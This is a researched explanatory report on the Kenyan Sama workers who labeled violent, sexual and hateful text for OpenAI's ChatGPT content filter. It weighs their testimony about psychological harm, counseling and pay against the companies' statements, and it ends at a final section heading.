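# Kenyan workers' accounts of labeling toxic content for OpenAI's ChatGPT

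## The labeling project and the people who described it

Between November 2021 and March 2022, a few dozen people in Nairobi, Kenya, read and categorized passages of text about sexual abuse, violence, self-harm and hate. This work is usually called data labeling. People assign categories to texts or images so that a machine-learning system can learn from the examples. The workers were employed by Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm called Samasource until 2021. Sama's client, OpenAI, wanted the categories to train a content filter, a model that detects harmful text. OpenAI later built the filter into ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. From January 2023, some of the workers told journalists that the job had damaged their mental health, that Sama's counseling had not helped and that the pay was low. Sama contested several of these points, and OpenAI said it had understood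 conditions to be better. In July 2023, four former workers took their complaints to Kenya's National Assembly.

### Why OpenAI wanted a filter, and how people helped to make it

OpenAI trained its earlier language model, GPT-3, on hundreds of billions of words of internet text, from which the model also learned to make violent, sexist and racist remarks. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), the TIME magazine investigation that made the project public, reported that even a team of hundreds would have needed decades to clean the training text by hand.

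Karen Hao, who covered the workers for The Wall Street Journal and again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), says in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that OpenAI was also trying to expand its commercial business at the time. Chatbots had already embarrassed other companies. Hao's examples in The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) include Microsoft's Tay, which the company took offline days after its launch in 2016, and the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which produced hate speech in 2021.

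To make a filter, developers collect harmful and harmless texts, and people read each one and assign it a category from a fixed list. Developers then use these labeled examples to train a classifier, a model that scores a text for each category, until it can score texts that nobody has read. They can run the classifier on a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, or on training data to remove harmful passages before the next model learns from them. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan labels contributed to both uses.

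This job differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. A labeler might read a paragraph about a football match and label it sport rather than cooking or travel, which gives the classifier one more example of sport. Someone doing RLHF might instead read two chatbot answers to the question of how long to boil an egg and mark the better one. Those judgments change how the chatbot itself writes.

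Press accounts often confuse this labeling with RLHF. The newsletter Big Technology, in an article that also appeared as TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, presents the Nairobi work as RLHF. OpenAI has added slightly to the confusion. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, its spokesperson counts data annotation among the company's ways of collecting "human feedback". That is loosely true, but the workers describe sorting passages into categories, not comparing a chatbot's answers.

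*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) describes how OpenAI built its filter. It is very probably the unnamed OpenAI paper that The Journal's podcast cites for the origin of the texts. The paper uses five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier also scores the most severe forms of the first three separately, giving eight scores in all.

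The labels divide sexual content into four grades: material involving minors, other acts that could be illegal, erotic content that depicts nothing illegal, and non-erotic content such as sex education. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the Nairobi teams, gave Big Technology a list of his team's labels, which included child sexual abuse material, illegal, erotic and nonsexual. Markov and colleagues refer only to "data vendors", so this overlap is the best available sign that the Nairobi teams worked on a version of the same scheme.

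The texts came from three sources. Some were public data, including pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. GPT-3 generated others because the researchers could find hardly any public examples for categories such as self-harm. The rest was traffic from OpenAI's products, with personal details masked. The podcast mentions the web text and the AI-generated text but not the product traffic, and it is unclear whether any of that traffic reached the workers in Nairobi.

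Harmful passages are rare in ordinary traffic. Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4 percent of passages in a random sample received any undesired label. They therefore used the current version of their classifier to select passages it scored as harmful or classified with low confidence, had people label them, and retrained the classifier on the results. About 40 percent of the passages chosen this way received an undesired label. OpenAI may have selected Sama's batches differently, but any efficient method of finding harmful text gives labelers a far higher proportion of it than users see.

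OpenAI's staff also held regular sessions on borderline cases. For each category, they audited ten passages that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier rated as more likely harmful than not. Perrigo found an internal document in which a Sama employee asked OpenAI in March 2022 how to label a story where consent was ambiguous, but the document contains no reply.

In the paper, adding 60,000 labeled passages of customer traffic to a training set of public and synthetic text raised the classifier's score for sexual content from 0.726 to 0.943, and its score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier finds harmful passages without flagging harmless ones. A perfect score is 1.) Annotators other than the Kenyan workers may have labeled those passages, but the filter clearly depended on people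 reading them. Only about 5 percent of the training samples were in languages other than English, and Hao says in the podcast that ChatGPT's safeguards work less well in Swahili, Kairu's language.

### From the first contracts to the last delivery

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama formed three teams, one for each subject. No team was dedicated to self-harm, but Alex Kairu, who worked on violent content, remembers passages about suicide, so that material probably went to his team. Most team members were agents, Sama's name for its most junior labelers. Quality analysts checked the agents' work, and team leaders ranked above both.

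The work began in November 2021. Some of the staff had come from more mundane projects. Bill Mulinya's team had been marking cars, trees and traffic signs in street scenes, and Mathenge had labeled images from laser scanners for self-driving cars.

The reports disagree about how many people took part. Perrigo gives a figure of around three dozen, the Journal about 50, and Wikipedia's *OpenAI and unions* exactly 51. The two higher figures are close enough that they may come from the same source, in which case they do not confirm each other. Perrigo may have counted the workers on the teams at one time, and the others may have counted everyone who passed through. A Quartz headline listed under AI Incident Database's *Incident 450* gives the number as 200 Kenyans. That looks like a confusion with the roughly 200 jobs lost in Nairobi when Sama stopped moderating content for Facebook in 2023.

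The payments suggest that the project involved less work than five months of full-time labeling by everyone. Both companies say that OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000, because the contracts ended early, and OpenAI puts their value at about $150,000. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, that sum covers 12,000 hours, or between seven and eight weeks of nine-hour shifts for 36 people. The teams may have filled up slowly, or Sama may not have billed for every hour on shift, but the totals alone are not enough to tell.

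In February 2022 Sama started a separate pilot for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images. A billing document that Perrigo reviewed lists a sample of 1,400 images and a payment of $787.50. Some of the images were classified as C4, OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. Within weeks Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned, and it delivered the last batch of labeled text in March.

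Sama blames the image pilot for its break with OpenAI. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after the work had begun, and that staff in East Africa objected right away. Sama then stopped the pilot, gave notice on the remaining projects and dismissed the people who had failed to vet the request. OpenAI calls the episode a miscommunication. It says it never intended anyone to collect C4 images and told Sama so as soon as it heard of them. It also says it did not open the files, so it cannot confirm whether they contained such images.

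Four Sama employees told Perrigo that their managers gave a different reason for dropping OpenAI, which was his earlier investigation of Sama. TIME had published that story, about the people in Nairobi who moderated Facebook posts, on February 14, 2022. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Sama was losing business over the story at the time. A Lufthansa subsidiary had Sama remove the evidence of their relationship from its website, and later ended the relationship. One worker recalls that human resources staff gave another reason when they broke the news at a meeting, saying that Sama did not want to expose its employees to such content again.

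The timing somewhat supports the workers' version but does not rule out Sama's. The image pilot took place in the same month, and Gonzalez gives no reason in the message Perrigo quotes. A company already in trouble over traumatic content would have had good reason to drop a client whose latest request involved illegal images, so both causes probably contributed. Perrigo was also reporting here on the effects of his own article, though he sets out Sama's explanation at length.

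Most of the team moved to other work at Sama, at lower pay, and others lost their jobs. The petition to the National Assembly says the workers were sent home when the contract ended. But three of its four signatories, Kairu, Mulinya and their colleague Mophat Okinyi, moved to other projects at Sama and left at the end of 2022, according to the Journal.

### Who spoke, and on what evidence

Perrigo told the Columbia Journalism Review that he learned of OpenAI's dealings with Sama after his Facebook story came out. His article has the best evidence of any account. He interviewed four Sama employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods, and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips. The contract terms, the image sample and Gonzalez's message therefore rest on written records, and OpenAI confirmed the purpose of the labeling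 and the number of images. Perrigo relied on the four employees for how the work affected people.

Workers began to speak under their own names later in 2023. Big Technology interviewed Mathenge and Okinyi, a quality analyst on his team, around May. Hao traveled to Kenya and interviewed Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya for the Journal, which released its first podcast on July 11. Later that month, the Journal published a print article by Hao and Deepa Seetharaman and a second podcast, *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023). The transcript of the first podcast misspells all three interviewees' names. Citizen Digital's report on the petition, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, gives the correct spellings, listing the petitioners as Richard Mwaura Mathenge, Mophat Ochieng Okinyi, Alex Mwaura Kairu and Bill Kelvin Mulinya.

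The Guardian's report on the petition was about the same four people. *Empire of AI* also discusses Okinyi, according to *The Dark Side of the AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, a reader's summary of the book. Mathenge has since spoken to Tech Policy Press as an administrator of the African Content Moderators Union. Much of the other coverage listed in the AI Incident Database only repeats TIME's reporting.

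Four people supply nearly all the named testimony, so the accounts in five publications are not independent of one another. TIME's four anonymous sources may include all, some or none of these people, so the main accounts come from four to eight workers, out of a group of 36 to 51. CBS News adds another Kenyan worker, Naftali Wambalo, who speaks about projects for Meta and OpenAI, but it is not clear that he belonged to these teams.

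The four petitioners were not typical members of the teams either. Mathenge and Mulinya were team leaders, and Okinyi was a quality analyst. Kairu was very likely a quality analyst too, since "culture analyst" in the podcast transcript looks like a mishearing. That leaves no agent among the named workers, although agents made up most of the workforce. Okinyi and Mathenge dealt with sexual content and Kairu with violence, but no one clearly speaks for the hate-speech team.

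By July 2023 all four were also asking parliament to act, which gave them a reason to put their case strongly. But they made claims under their own names that Sama could check against its records, and Okinyi's account of his marriage and mental health is much the same in Big Technology as in the Journal. Their agreement with one another is weaker evidence because they were colleagues who had organized together, and it doesn't show how the other thirty or forty people fared.

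## Psychological harm and the counseling on offer

The Nairobi workers' testimony is strong evidence that the work distressed them while they did it. It is fairly good evidence of lasting impairment, at least for the few people who spoke under their own names. It doesn't establish that any of them had a psychiatric disorder such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Coverage tends to call all three "trauma" without distinguishing them.

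The petition's signatories wrote that they had "developed severe mental illnesses", and ITWeb Africa quotes a list that includes PTSD, depression, anxiety, paranoia and insomnia. OpenAI did not respond to that claim. The same men's interviews describe symptoms and their consequences, but no clinical assessment.

### What the workers describe

Kairu, who labeled violent passages, told Hao that he had nightmares and became afraid of other people and of the dark. An everyday object in someone's hand could bring the texts back to him. He asked his brother to keep him company before he slept because he expected to scream in his sleep. He had always been outgoing, according to The Wall Street Journal, but he withdrew from people as the project went on. After it ended, Sama moved him to labeling images of cars. *It's destroyed me completely* (Rowe, 2023), the Guardian article on the petition, reports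 that his mental health was deteriorating by then and that he wishes someone had asked what he was going through.

Okinyi's story is the best known. He had married a neighbor and doted on her young daughter. He didn't tell his wife what he was reading at work because he didn't want to scare her. He says he began to keep his distance from the girl because being near her reminded him of the texts, and he stopped feeling anything for his wife. One day she asked him to bring home fish for dinner. When he came home with three pieces, one for each of them, she and her daughter had moved out. She told him he had changed and she no longer understood him. She declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal, so the only public account of why she left is his.

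Okinyi gave other reporters more detail about his health. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, Big Technology, 2023) lists insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He was still struggling when the article came out, 14 months after Sama's last delivery to OpenAI. He told Rowe that images came into his mind when he was alone or about to sleep, and that he had started avoiding people and imagining bad things about those around him. He also said his wife was pregnant when she left.

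Mathenge talks mostly about his team. He told Kantrowitz that he could tell when its members were not doing well and did not want to come to work. At the end of the day they would join a group call and tell one another about the worst things they had read. The calls may have been a relief, but they also meant hearing about passages that someone else had labeled. Of the accounts from named sources, Mathenge's comes closest to evidence about the agents, because he watched them every day. But he saw only how they behaved, and they may have had other reasons for not wanting to come to work.

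All four employees who spoke to Perrigo said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a passage he had read and called the experience "torture". He said that reading such texts all week left him disturbed by Friday. These accounts are the earliest, and the workers gave them anonymously before anyone had petitioned parliament, so they are less open to the suspicion that a campaign shaped them. However, some of the four may be among the men who later gave their names.

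*Empire of AI* adds detail about Okinyi but doesn't appear to add another witness from the teams. Hao told Hendrix (2025) in the Tech Policy Press interview *Decolonizing the Future* that she had left Kairu out of the book. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide, quotes Hao's description of Okinyi's "sanity fraying" and says that his brother, a writer, lost his job to ChatGPT after its release. The guide calls Okinyi's partner a long-term girlfriend, while the newspapers call her his wife. It also says he was laid off in March 2022, while the Journal reports that he moved to other work at Sama. These may be the guide's errors, and neither affects the core of his story. In The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025), Hao recalls crying at her hotel after a Kenyan worker, evidently Okinyi, told her about losing his family. She clearly believed him, but her reaction isn't independent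 evidence of what caused the separation.

### How many passages they read

The workload determined how much disturbing text workers read and affected whether they had time to see a counselor. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Okinyi told Rowe that he viewed up to 700 a day. Hendrix mentions that Okinyi had a quota of 15,000 pieces of content a month, or about 680 per working day. This is close to 700, but both numbers probably come from Okinyi himself.

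People typically read English silently at around 240 words a minute, or about 130,000 words in nine hours. The last column below divides that total by the number of passages. The real limits would be lower, because the calculation leaves no time for pausing or choosing labels.

| Passages per shift | Who gives the figure | Time for each | Longest average passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Sama, to Perrigo | 7 min 43 s | 1,850 words |
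| 150 | Employees, to Perrigo (low end) | 3 min 36 s | 860 words |
| 250 | Employees, to Perrigo (high end) | 2 min 10 s | 520 words |
| 700 | Okinyi, to Rowe (upper limit) | 46 s | 185 words |

Whether each figure is plausible depends on how long the texts were. Perrigo reports that they ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. According to The Wall Street Journal, they were at most two sentences long at first and later as long as five or six paragraphs. A person could read 700 two-sentence passages in about two hours. If the passages averaged 500 words, reading 700 would take about 24 hours, 250 would take almost the whole shift, and 150 would take a little over five hours. A worker could read 70 passages within a shift even if they were 1,000 words each.

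So the figures could all be correct for different months, with high counts early on and lower ones as the texts got longer. Sama didn't allow for this, since it rejected the figure of 250 without mentioning any period. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets.

A simpler explanation for Okinyi's number is that he was a quality analyst, checking other agents' labels. Ten agents labeling 70 passages each would give him 700 to check, as would three agents labeling about 230 each. A checker can also stop reading once the label is clearly right. None of the accounts gives the number of agents per analyst or the share of labels that analysts reviewed, so this is a guess, but it makes more sense than treating 700 as an ordinary agent's load.

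The size of the whole project somewhat favors Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift over the workers' 150 to 250. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages. OpenAI puts the contracts at roughly $150,000, which would have paid for about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. At 70 passages a shift, workers would have produced 93,000 labels. At 150 to 250, they would have produced between 200,000 and 333,000, which is too many unless several people labeled each passage. Developers often collect several labels for one text to catch mistakes, so the workers' figure remains possible.

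Even Sama's figure of 70 passages per shift implies heavy exposure. If about 40 percent were harmful, as in the batches that Markov and colleagues selected, an agent would have read about 28 harmful passages every shift.

### Whether counseling was available and whether it helped

Sama offered counseling. The four employees who spoke to Perrigo said they were entitled to sessions with "wellness" counselors, and both Okinyi and Mathenge describe what the counselors asked. The petition's statement, quoted by ITWeb Africa, that the workers "were not afforded psychosocial support" is therefore too strong if it means that there was no counseling. The petitioners may have meant that the counseling was too poor to count as support.

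The two sides contradict each other most directly on access to counseling. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called it "incorrect" that staff had access only to group sessions. It said they were entitled to both kinds, with licensed therapists they could reach at any time. It later told Rowe that the therapists were available around the clock and that medical benefits reimbursed the cost of psychiatrists.

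The accounts may conflict partly because a labeler with a quota can't easily leave the desk to see a therapist, even one on call at all hours, especially if speed affects the labeler's pay. The refused requests for individual counseling are harder to reconcile with Sama's account, because Sama says workers were entitled to it. Appointment records and the requests themselves would show who is right. Without them, the workers' version has the advantage of being specific, and all four agreed that sessions were rare. Sama's statements describe the counseling available to staff but give no figures for how often they used it.

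No worker who has spoken about the counseling sessions says they helped. Okinyi complained to The Wall Street Journal that after eight hours of reading he would get a session of 30 minutes or an hour in which someone asked about his day or his plans. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that the counselor "was not professional" and asked for people's names and how they found their work. Such questions are a normal way to open a first meeting, and it is unclear from the interviews how many sessions either man attended. Mathenge's view that the counselor was unqualified also conflicts with Sama's statement that its therapists were licensed, which the company could presumably prove. Okinyi's complaint to Rowe that the counselors did not understand what content moderation does to people is more persuasive, because that could be true even of a licensed therapist with no experience of this kind of work.

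Sama also told The Wall Street Journal that its leaders had not known about the project's psychological impact, and that staff could use prayer and meditation rooms. But in Rowe's report, Mathenge says he tried to tell the wellness department what was happening to his team and found it "very non-committal". If so, at least one part of Sama was warned, though it may not have passed the warning on. Human resources staff reportedly said the project was ending to spare people such content, which also suggests that the company had some idea of the effects.

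In its defense, OpenAI told Perrigo and Kantrowitz in nearly identical statements that it had understood that Sama provided wellness programs and individual counseling, let workers opt out of any task without penalty, limited their exposure to explicit content and gave sensitive material to people with specific training. The workers' accounts partly contradict the claim about wellness programs and counseling. They also make a meaningful exposure limit doubtful, since Mathenge describes working nine hours a day, five days a week, although Sama might argue that 70 passages a shift was itself a limit. The interviews offer little evidence about opt-outs.

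OpenAI doesn't explain in its statements how it checked any of this during the work. It told Kantrowitz that it had asked Sama for more information about conditions, and that Sama then said it was leaving content moderation. Sama announced that exit in January 2023. If OpenAI was referring to that announcement, it asked about ten months after the last delivery, too late to help anyone on the teams.

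### Whether the work caused the harm

The best evidence that the texts caused the workers' symptoms is that the symptoms matched what they had read. Kairu, who read about violence, began to expect it from the people around him, and Okinyi, who read about child abuse, started avoiding his stepdaughter. Low pay or an insecure job would not easily produce such specific fears, so the labeling very probably caused at least some of the distress during the project.

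The cause of the problems that lasted is harder to establish. The men also lost a project that paid better than the next one, in an economy still suffering from the pandemic. Okinyi's separation may have resulted from his depression and then worsened it. His wife's reported words support his claim that he had changed, but she is not reported to have blamed the texts.

A convincing study of whether the work harmed the labelers would need some record of their mental health before November 2021. Clinicians would then have to assess them and a comparison group afterwards, preferably without knowing who had done which job. Sama employees who kept labeling street scenes for self-driving cars would have made a good comparison group. If the text labelers had fared worse than these colleagues, and those who read the most toxic text had fared worst, there would be little doubt that the work harmed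 them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Research on other moderators gives some indirect support. In a peer-reviewed survey that Ruth Spence and colleagues published in 2024, content moderators who saw distressing material more frequently also reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from contact with other people's traumatic experiences). The researchers surveyed moderators at a single point in time, so the results can't show whether the exposure or the symptoms came first.

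Hao says in Scientific American that OpenAI's Kenyan labelers suffered the same kinds of trauma as social media moderators, but she cites no clinical data there. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that assesses working conditions, is more careful in its report on Sama, describing the risks of mental health harm at Sama and similar firms as workers' allegations.

The closest clinical evidence concerns Sama's former Facebook moderators. In December 2024, lawyers suing Meta and Sama filed reports in a Nairobi court from Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. Kanyanya had assessed 144 of the 185 moderators in the case and diagnosed PTSD, anxiety and depressive disorders. A psychiatrist's diagnoses are much stronger evidence than symptoms described to a reporter. But Kanyanya made these for one side in a lawsuit, and the people assessed had chosen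 to sue and then volunteered to be examined, so the diagnoses don't give the rate of illness among all of Sama's moderators.

The Facebook moderators' PTSD figures are also a poor guide to the rate of PTSD among the OpenAI labelers. The moderators watched videos and looked at images of real events, and many did so for years, whereas the labelers read text for about five months. Text can still be disturbing. Mulinya told The Wall Street Journal that you couldn't read a passage without thinking about what was happening in it, and Okinyi said that the words became graphic in his mind.

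Some of the passages were also invented, which may matter for a diagnosis of PTSD. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Repeated exposure to the details of such events can count, but exposure through electronic media or pictures counts only if it is part of a person's job. Labelers who read accounts of real abuse could therefore meet the requirement. It is less clear whether a story written by GPT-3 would qualify, since the events in it never happened. The distress could be just as great, especially if the reader couldn't tell which passages were real. A clinician could still diagnose depression or an anxiety disorder, neither of which requires a traumatic event.

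## What the workers earned and what OpenAI paid

According to the best available account, the agents who did most of the labeling took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Perrigo took these figures from contracts, payslips and interviews, and CBS News later saw documents with the same $12.50 rate. The disputes are about what the better-paid workers earned, what else the $12.50 had to cover, and whether the pay was low for Nairobi.

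Sama paid labelers a fixed monthly basic salary, a monthly bonus because the material was explicit, and commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Take-home pay is the total of these after tax. The billing rate is the $12.50 that OpenAI paid Sama, and no worker received that amount.

### Why the hourly figures differ

Three employees told Perrigo that an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or $170. The explicit-content bonus added about $70, for a total of about $240. At $1.32 an hour, that is about 182 hours of work, or 20 nine-hour shifts, slightly less than the 21 or 22 weekdays in most months.

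This calculation leaves out tax and commission, but both were probably small. Under Kenya's tax bands at the time, income tax on $240 would have been about $11, not counting health and pension contributions. An agent who exceeded every target could earn $1.44 an hour, about $22 a month more than at $1.32.

Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top. The quality analysts in Perrigo's reporting took home at most $2 an hour, or $364 for a 182-hour month, so Sama's range probably includes team leaders or people above them. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that Sama also gave the news site Quartz a monthly range of 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323). Even the top of that range is only $1.77 an hour for a 182-hour month.

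The exchange rate may explain most of the gap between the two lowest figures, $1.32 and $1.46. Perrigo appears to have converted at about 124 shillings to the dollar, the rate when he published in January 2023. At the rate during the project, about 113, his $1.32 would be $1.44. But Sama used a 2023 rate for the figures it gave Quartz, so it may have done the same for the $1.46 figure.

Mathenge gives a still lower figure in TheWrap, where he puts his and his colleagues' pay at about $1 an hour and sometimes less. As a team leader he should have earned more than an agent, so this is unlikely to be his own full take-home pay. It does fit an agent's basic salary of 93 cents an hour, excluding the bonus. He may also have been counting unpaid overtime.

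Other published figures add little. The Wall Street Journal gives $1.50 to $3.75, which appears to be Sama's range, rounded. Futurism, summarizing the Guardian's report on the petition, attributes $1.46 to $3.74 to the former moderators. Sama had given Perrigo the same figures six months earlier, so Futurism's attribution is weak evidence that the workers agreed with the company.

### How much of the $12.50 reached the workers

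| Whose pay | Hourly amount | $12.50 divided by that amount |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (payslips and interviews) | $1.32 to $1.44 | 9.5 to 8.7 |
| Quality analysts who met every target (payslips and interviews) | $2.00 | 6.3 |
| Sama's range, roles unspecified | $1.46 to $3.74 | 8.6 to 3.3 |
| Mathenge's estimate | about $1 or less | 12.5 or more |

The ratio of what OpenAI paid to what workers earned varies so much mainly because the pay figures are for different jobs. It is three for someone at the top of Sama's pay range and nine for an ordinary agent, so the higher ratio is the relevant one for the typical worker on these teams.

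Sama told Perrigo that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labelers, quality analysts and team leaders. This is a reasonable objection to treating the difference as profit. Suppose Sama billed OpenAI only for agents' hours, and that ten agents at $1.44 needed two analysts at $2 and a team leader at $3.74. Take-home pay for all 13 people would then be about $22 for every $125 billed, or 18 percent, compared with 12 percent for the agents alone. The other 82 percent would have to cover taxes, insurance, offices, computers, counselors, managers and sales staff, and any profit left after that can't be calculated from these figures.

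Comparing hourly rates may also understate the workers' share of the money. If Sama paid 36 people $240 a month for five months, their pay came to $43,200, or 29 percent of the roughly $150,000 that OpenAI says the contracts were worth. Their share is only 11 percent if calculated from the hourly rates, $1.32 out of $12.50. The difference would arise if Sama paid people for hours it could not bill. If the teams filled up slowly, the true share was between the two figures.

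*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) argues that Sama's business transfers a great deal of value from labelers to senior managers and investors. It cites a $70 million funding round and an estimate that directors in North America earn over $300,000 a year, about 125 times an entry-level worker's salary. These figures show how unequal pay was within the company, but they are weak evidence of its margin on the OpenAI contracts. The researchers' interviews with managers also suggest that Sama's main backers would accept lower margins than most venture investors.

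OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known the workers were getting only a small fraction of the fee. It told Kantrowitz that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. OpenAI was probably describing the fee, though it may have thought the labelers themselves received $12.50, which would have left Sama nothing for its other costs. OpenAI also told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for paying its employees, which suggests OpenAI left wages to Sama.

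### Whether the pay was low

Kenya sets minimum wages by occupation and location, and Perrigo compares the agents with receptionists in Nairobi, whose minimum was $1.52 an hour. Over 182 hours, a receptionist would have earned $277, or $37 more than an agent before commission. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama, because the agents' figure is after tax and the legal minimum is before tax. With tax added back, the lowest-paid agents earned about $1.38 an hour, and those who met every target earned roughly as much as the receptionist.

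This doesn't show that Sama broke the law, since labelers are not receptionists. The minimum wage for general laborers in Nairobi was about 13,600 shillings a month until May 2022, well below an agent's basic salary. Sama told Quartz that it paid "more than double the minimum wage in Kenya". An agent's pay was more than double the laborers' minimum only if the explicit-content bonus is counted.

Sama also told Quartz that a comparable US wage would be $30 to $45 an hour, which is much harder to defend. Sama's own monthly pay range works out to $1.15 to $1.77 an hour, so American prices would have to be about 25 times Kenyan prices for the two wages to buy the same amount. They are closer to three times as high.

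A living wage is a more demanding standard, the pay a worker needs to give a family a basic but decent life in a particular place. The Anker method, which Sama says it uses, estimates it from local prices for food, housing, schooling and other needs. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Kenya* page lists Anker studies for rural Kericho, a tea-growing area, and for Lake Naivasha, which represents smaller towns, but none for Nairobi. In Kericho, the living wage before tax was 26,932 shillings a month in June 2022, according to the Global Living Wage Coalition (2023).

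Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama's impact team calculated a figure of 27,469 shillings for its Kenyan offices in 2022. This was 14.3 percent higher than in 2021, so the 2021 figure must have been about 24,000. The 2022 figure is only 2 percent above the one for rural Kericho, a suspiciously small difference for a capital city.

An agent's basic salary of 21,000 shillings was below all these figures, but the bonus raised it above them, to about 29,600. The bonus should probably not count, because a living wage is a standard for ordinary work, and an agent who went back to labeling street scenes lost the bonus.

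Even with the bonus, the pay may have fallen short of a living wage estimated specifically for Nairobi. The Coalition's more recent figures are 34,604 shillings for Kericho and 40,655 for Lake Naivasha, a difference of 17 percent. If the same difference held in 2022, the living wage in a smaller town would have been about 31,600 shillings, and Nairobi is probably more expensive.

The OpenAI agents' basic salary was typical for Sama, and their bonus put them ahead of workers on its ordinary annotation projects. Workers on those projects in 2023 told Muldoon and colleagues that newcomers started on 20,000 shillings, and one showed them a payslip with a basic salary of 23,805. Managers estimated that Sama paid 10 to 15 percent above the market rate, although the company had told Quartz that its pay was nearly double that of other content moderation firms in East Africa. Muldoon and colleagues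 also cite a randomized trial from 2017 to 2020 in which people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40 percent more on average than those who did not.

The $70 bonus added 41 percent to a salary of $170, or 38 cents an hour. That comes to 5 cents a passage at Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, and 1.4 cents at the workers' upper figure of 250. These figures don't show whether the bonus was fair compensation for reading the material.

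Kairu told The Wall Street Journal that the money was not nearly enough for what the work did to him. The bonus added up to $350 over five months, about two months' basic salary. Anyone who missed more than two months of work because of their symptoms would have lost more in wages alone than they gained from the bonus.

### What Fairwork found at Sama

Sama told The Wall Street Journal that it paid content moderators according to a recognized living-wage formula. The Oxford project Fairwork examined this claim in 2023 at Sama's invitation. Its researchers visited two Sama centers in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, that April and May, and conducted 46 interviews with workers and managers (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*). Sama helped arrange some of the interviews, and the researchers found other current and former employees without the company's knowledge.

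Fairwork gave Sama zero out of ten on the initial evidence. It scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with up to two points for each. It awards a point only when it has clear evidence that the company meets the standard, so a missing point doesn't prove a violation.

The researchers found two main problems with pay. Some workers had to work late or at weekends without pay to meet their targets, and one reported working 60 hours a week or more. Sama also treated its living-wage figure as a guideline and paid some workers well below it. A senior manager told Muldoon and colleagues, who drew on the same fieldwork, that everyone reached the benchmark once bonuses and benefits were included. On that reasoning, the OpenAI agents would also have earned a living wage.

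Sama responded with 24 changes. It promised to end unpaid overtime and, from September 2023, to pay everyone a living wage before bonuses. Cant and colleagues say this raised pay by up to 15 percent for about 4,000 workers. Fairwork then gave Sama five points out of ten, including both points for pay.

The changes came 18 months after the OpenAI project ended, and the fieldwork began after Sama had left content moderation, so the assessment can't confirm what the OpenAI teams earned. But it gives reason to doubt Sama's statement about a living-wage formula, and it lends some support to Mathenge's estimate. An agent on $240 a month who worked 60-hour weeks without overtime pay would have earned about 92 cents an hour.

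In its follow-up, Fairwork (2025) lowered Sama's score to three. Sama had refused access to its sites, so the researchers recruited 32 workers through other channels. Workers again reported unpaid overtime, including compulsory wellness sessions outside paid hours, and Sama changed its policy to count that time as work. Fairwork withheld the living-wage point because Sama's formula left workers' dependents out of the cost of food. Sama's minimum salary in Kenya rose to 30,805 shillings a month in August 2025, still less than the Coalition's figure for rural Kericho.

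### What workers lost when the project ended

The workers objected when they heard in late February 2022 that the OpenAI work was ending. One of them told Perrigo that they had called the work "a way to provide for our families". Their reaction is good evidence that they had no better-paid work available, but it doesn't show that they thought the pay was fair.

Most of the agents moved to projects without the explicit-content bonus, which cut the pay of an agent on $240 a month by 29 percent. The contracts had been due to run for another eight months, so each agent lost about $560 in bonuses, more than three months' basic salary.

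Others lost their jobs, according to Perrigo. Sama maintains that it offered employees roles on other moderation projects, Futurism reports. Both accounts could be true if some people turned the offers down. Offering more moderation work would have been odd, though, because Sama had just said it wanted to spare its staff such content. Some workers may have gone "on the bench", Sama's term for waiting without pay for a new project. Workers told Muldoon and colleagues in 2023 that this could last for months.

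Okinyi and Mulinya later found data work at other companies and said their new jobs involved no toxic content. Kairu was unemployed when The Wall Street Journal released its podcast in July 2023.

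## What the workers knew, how they judged their part, and what they demanded

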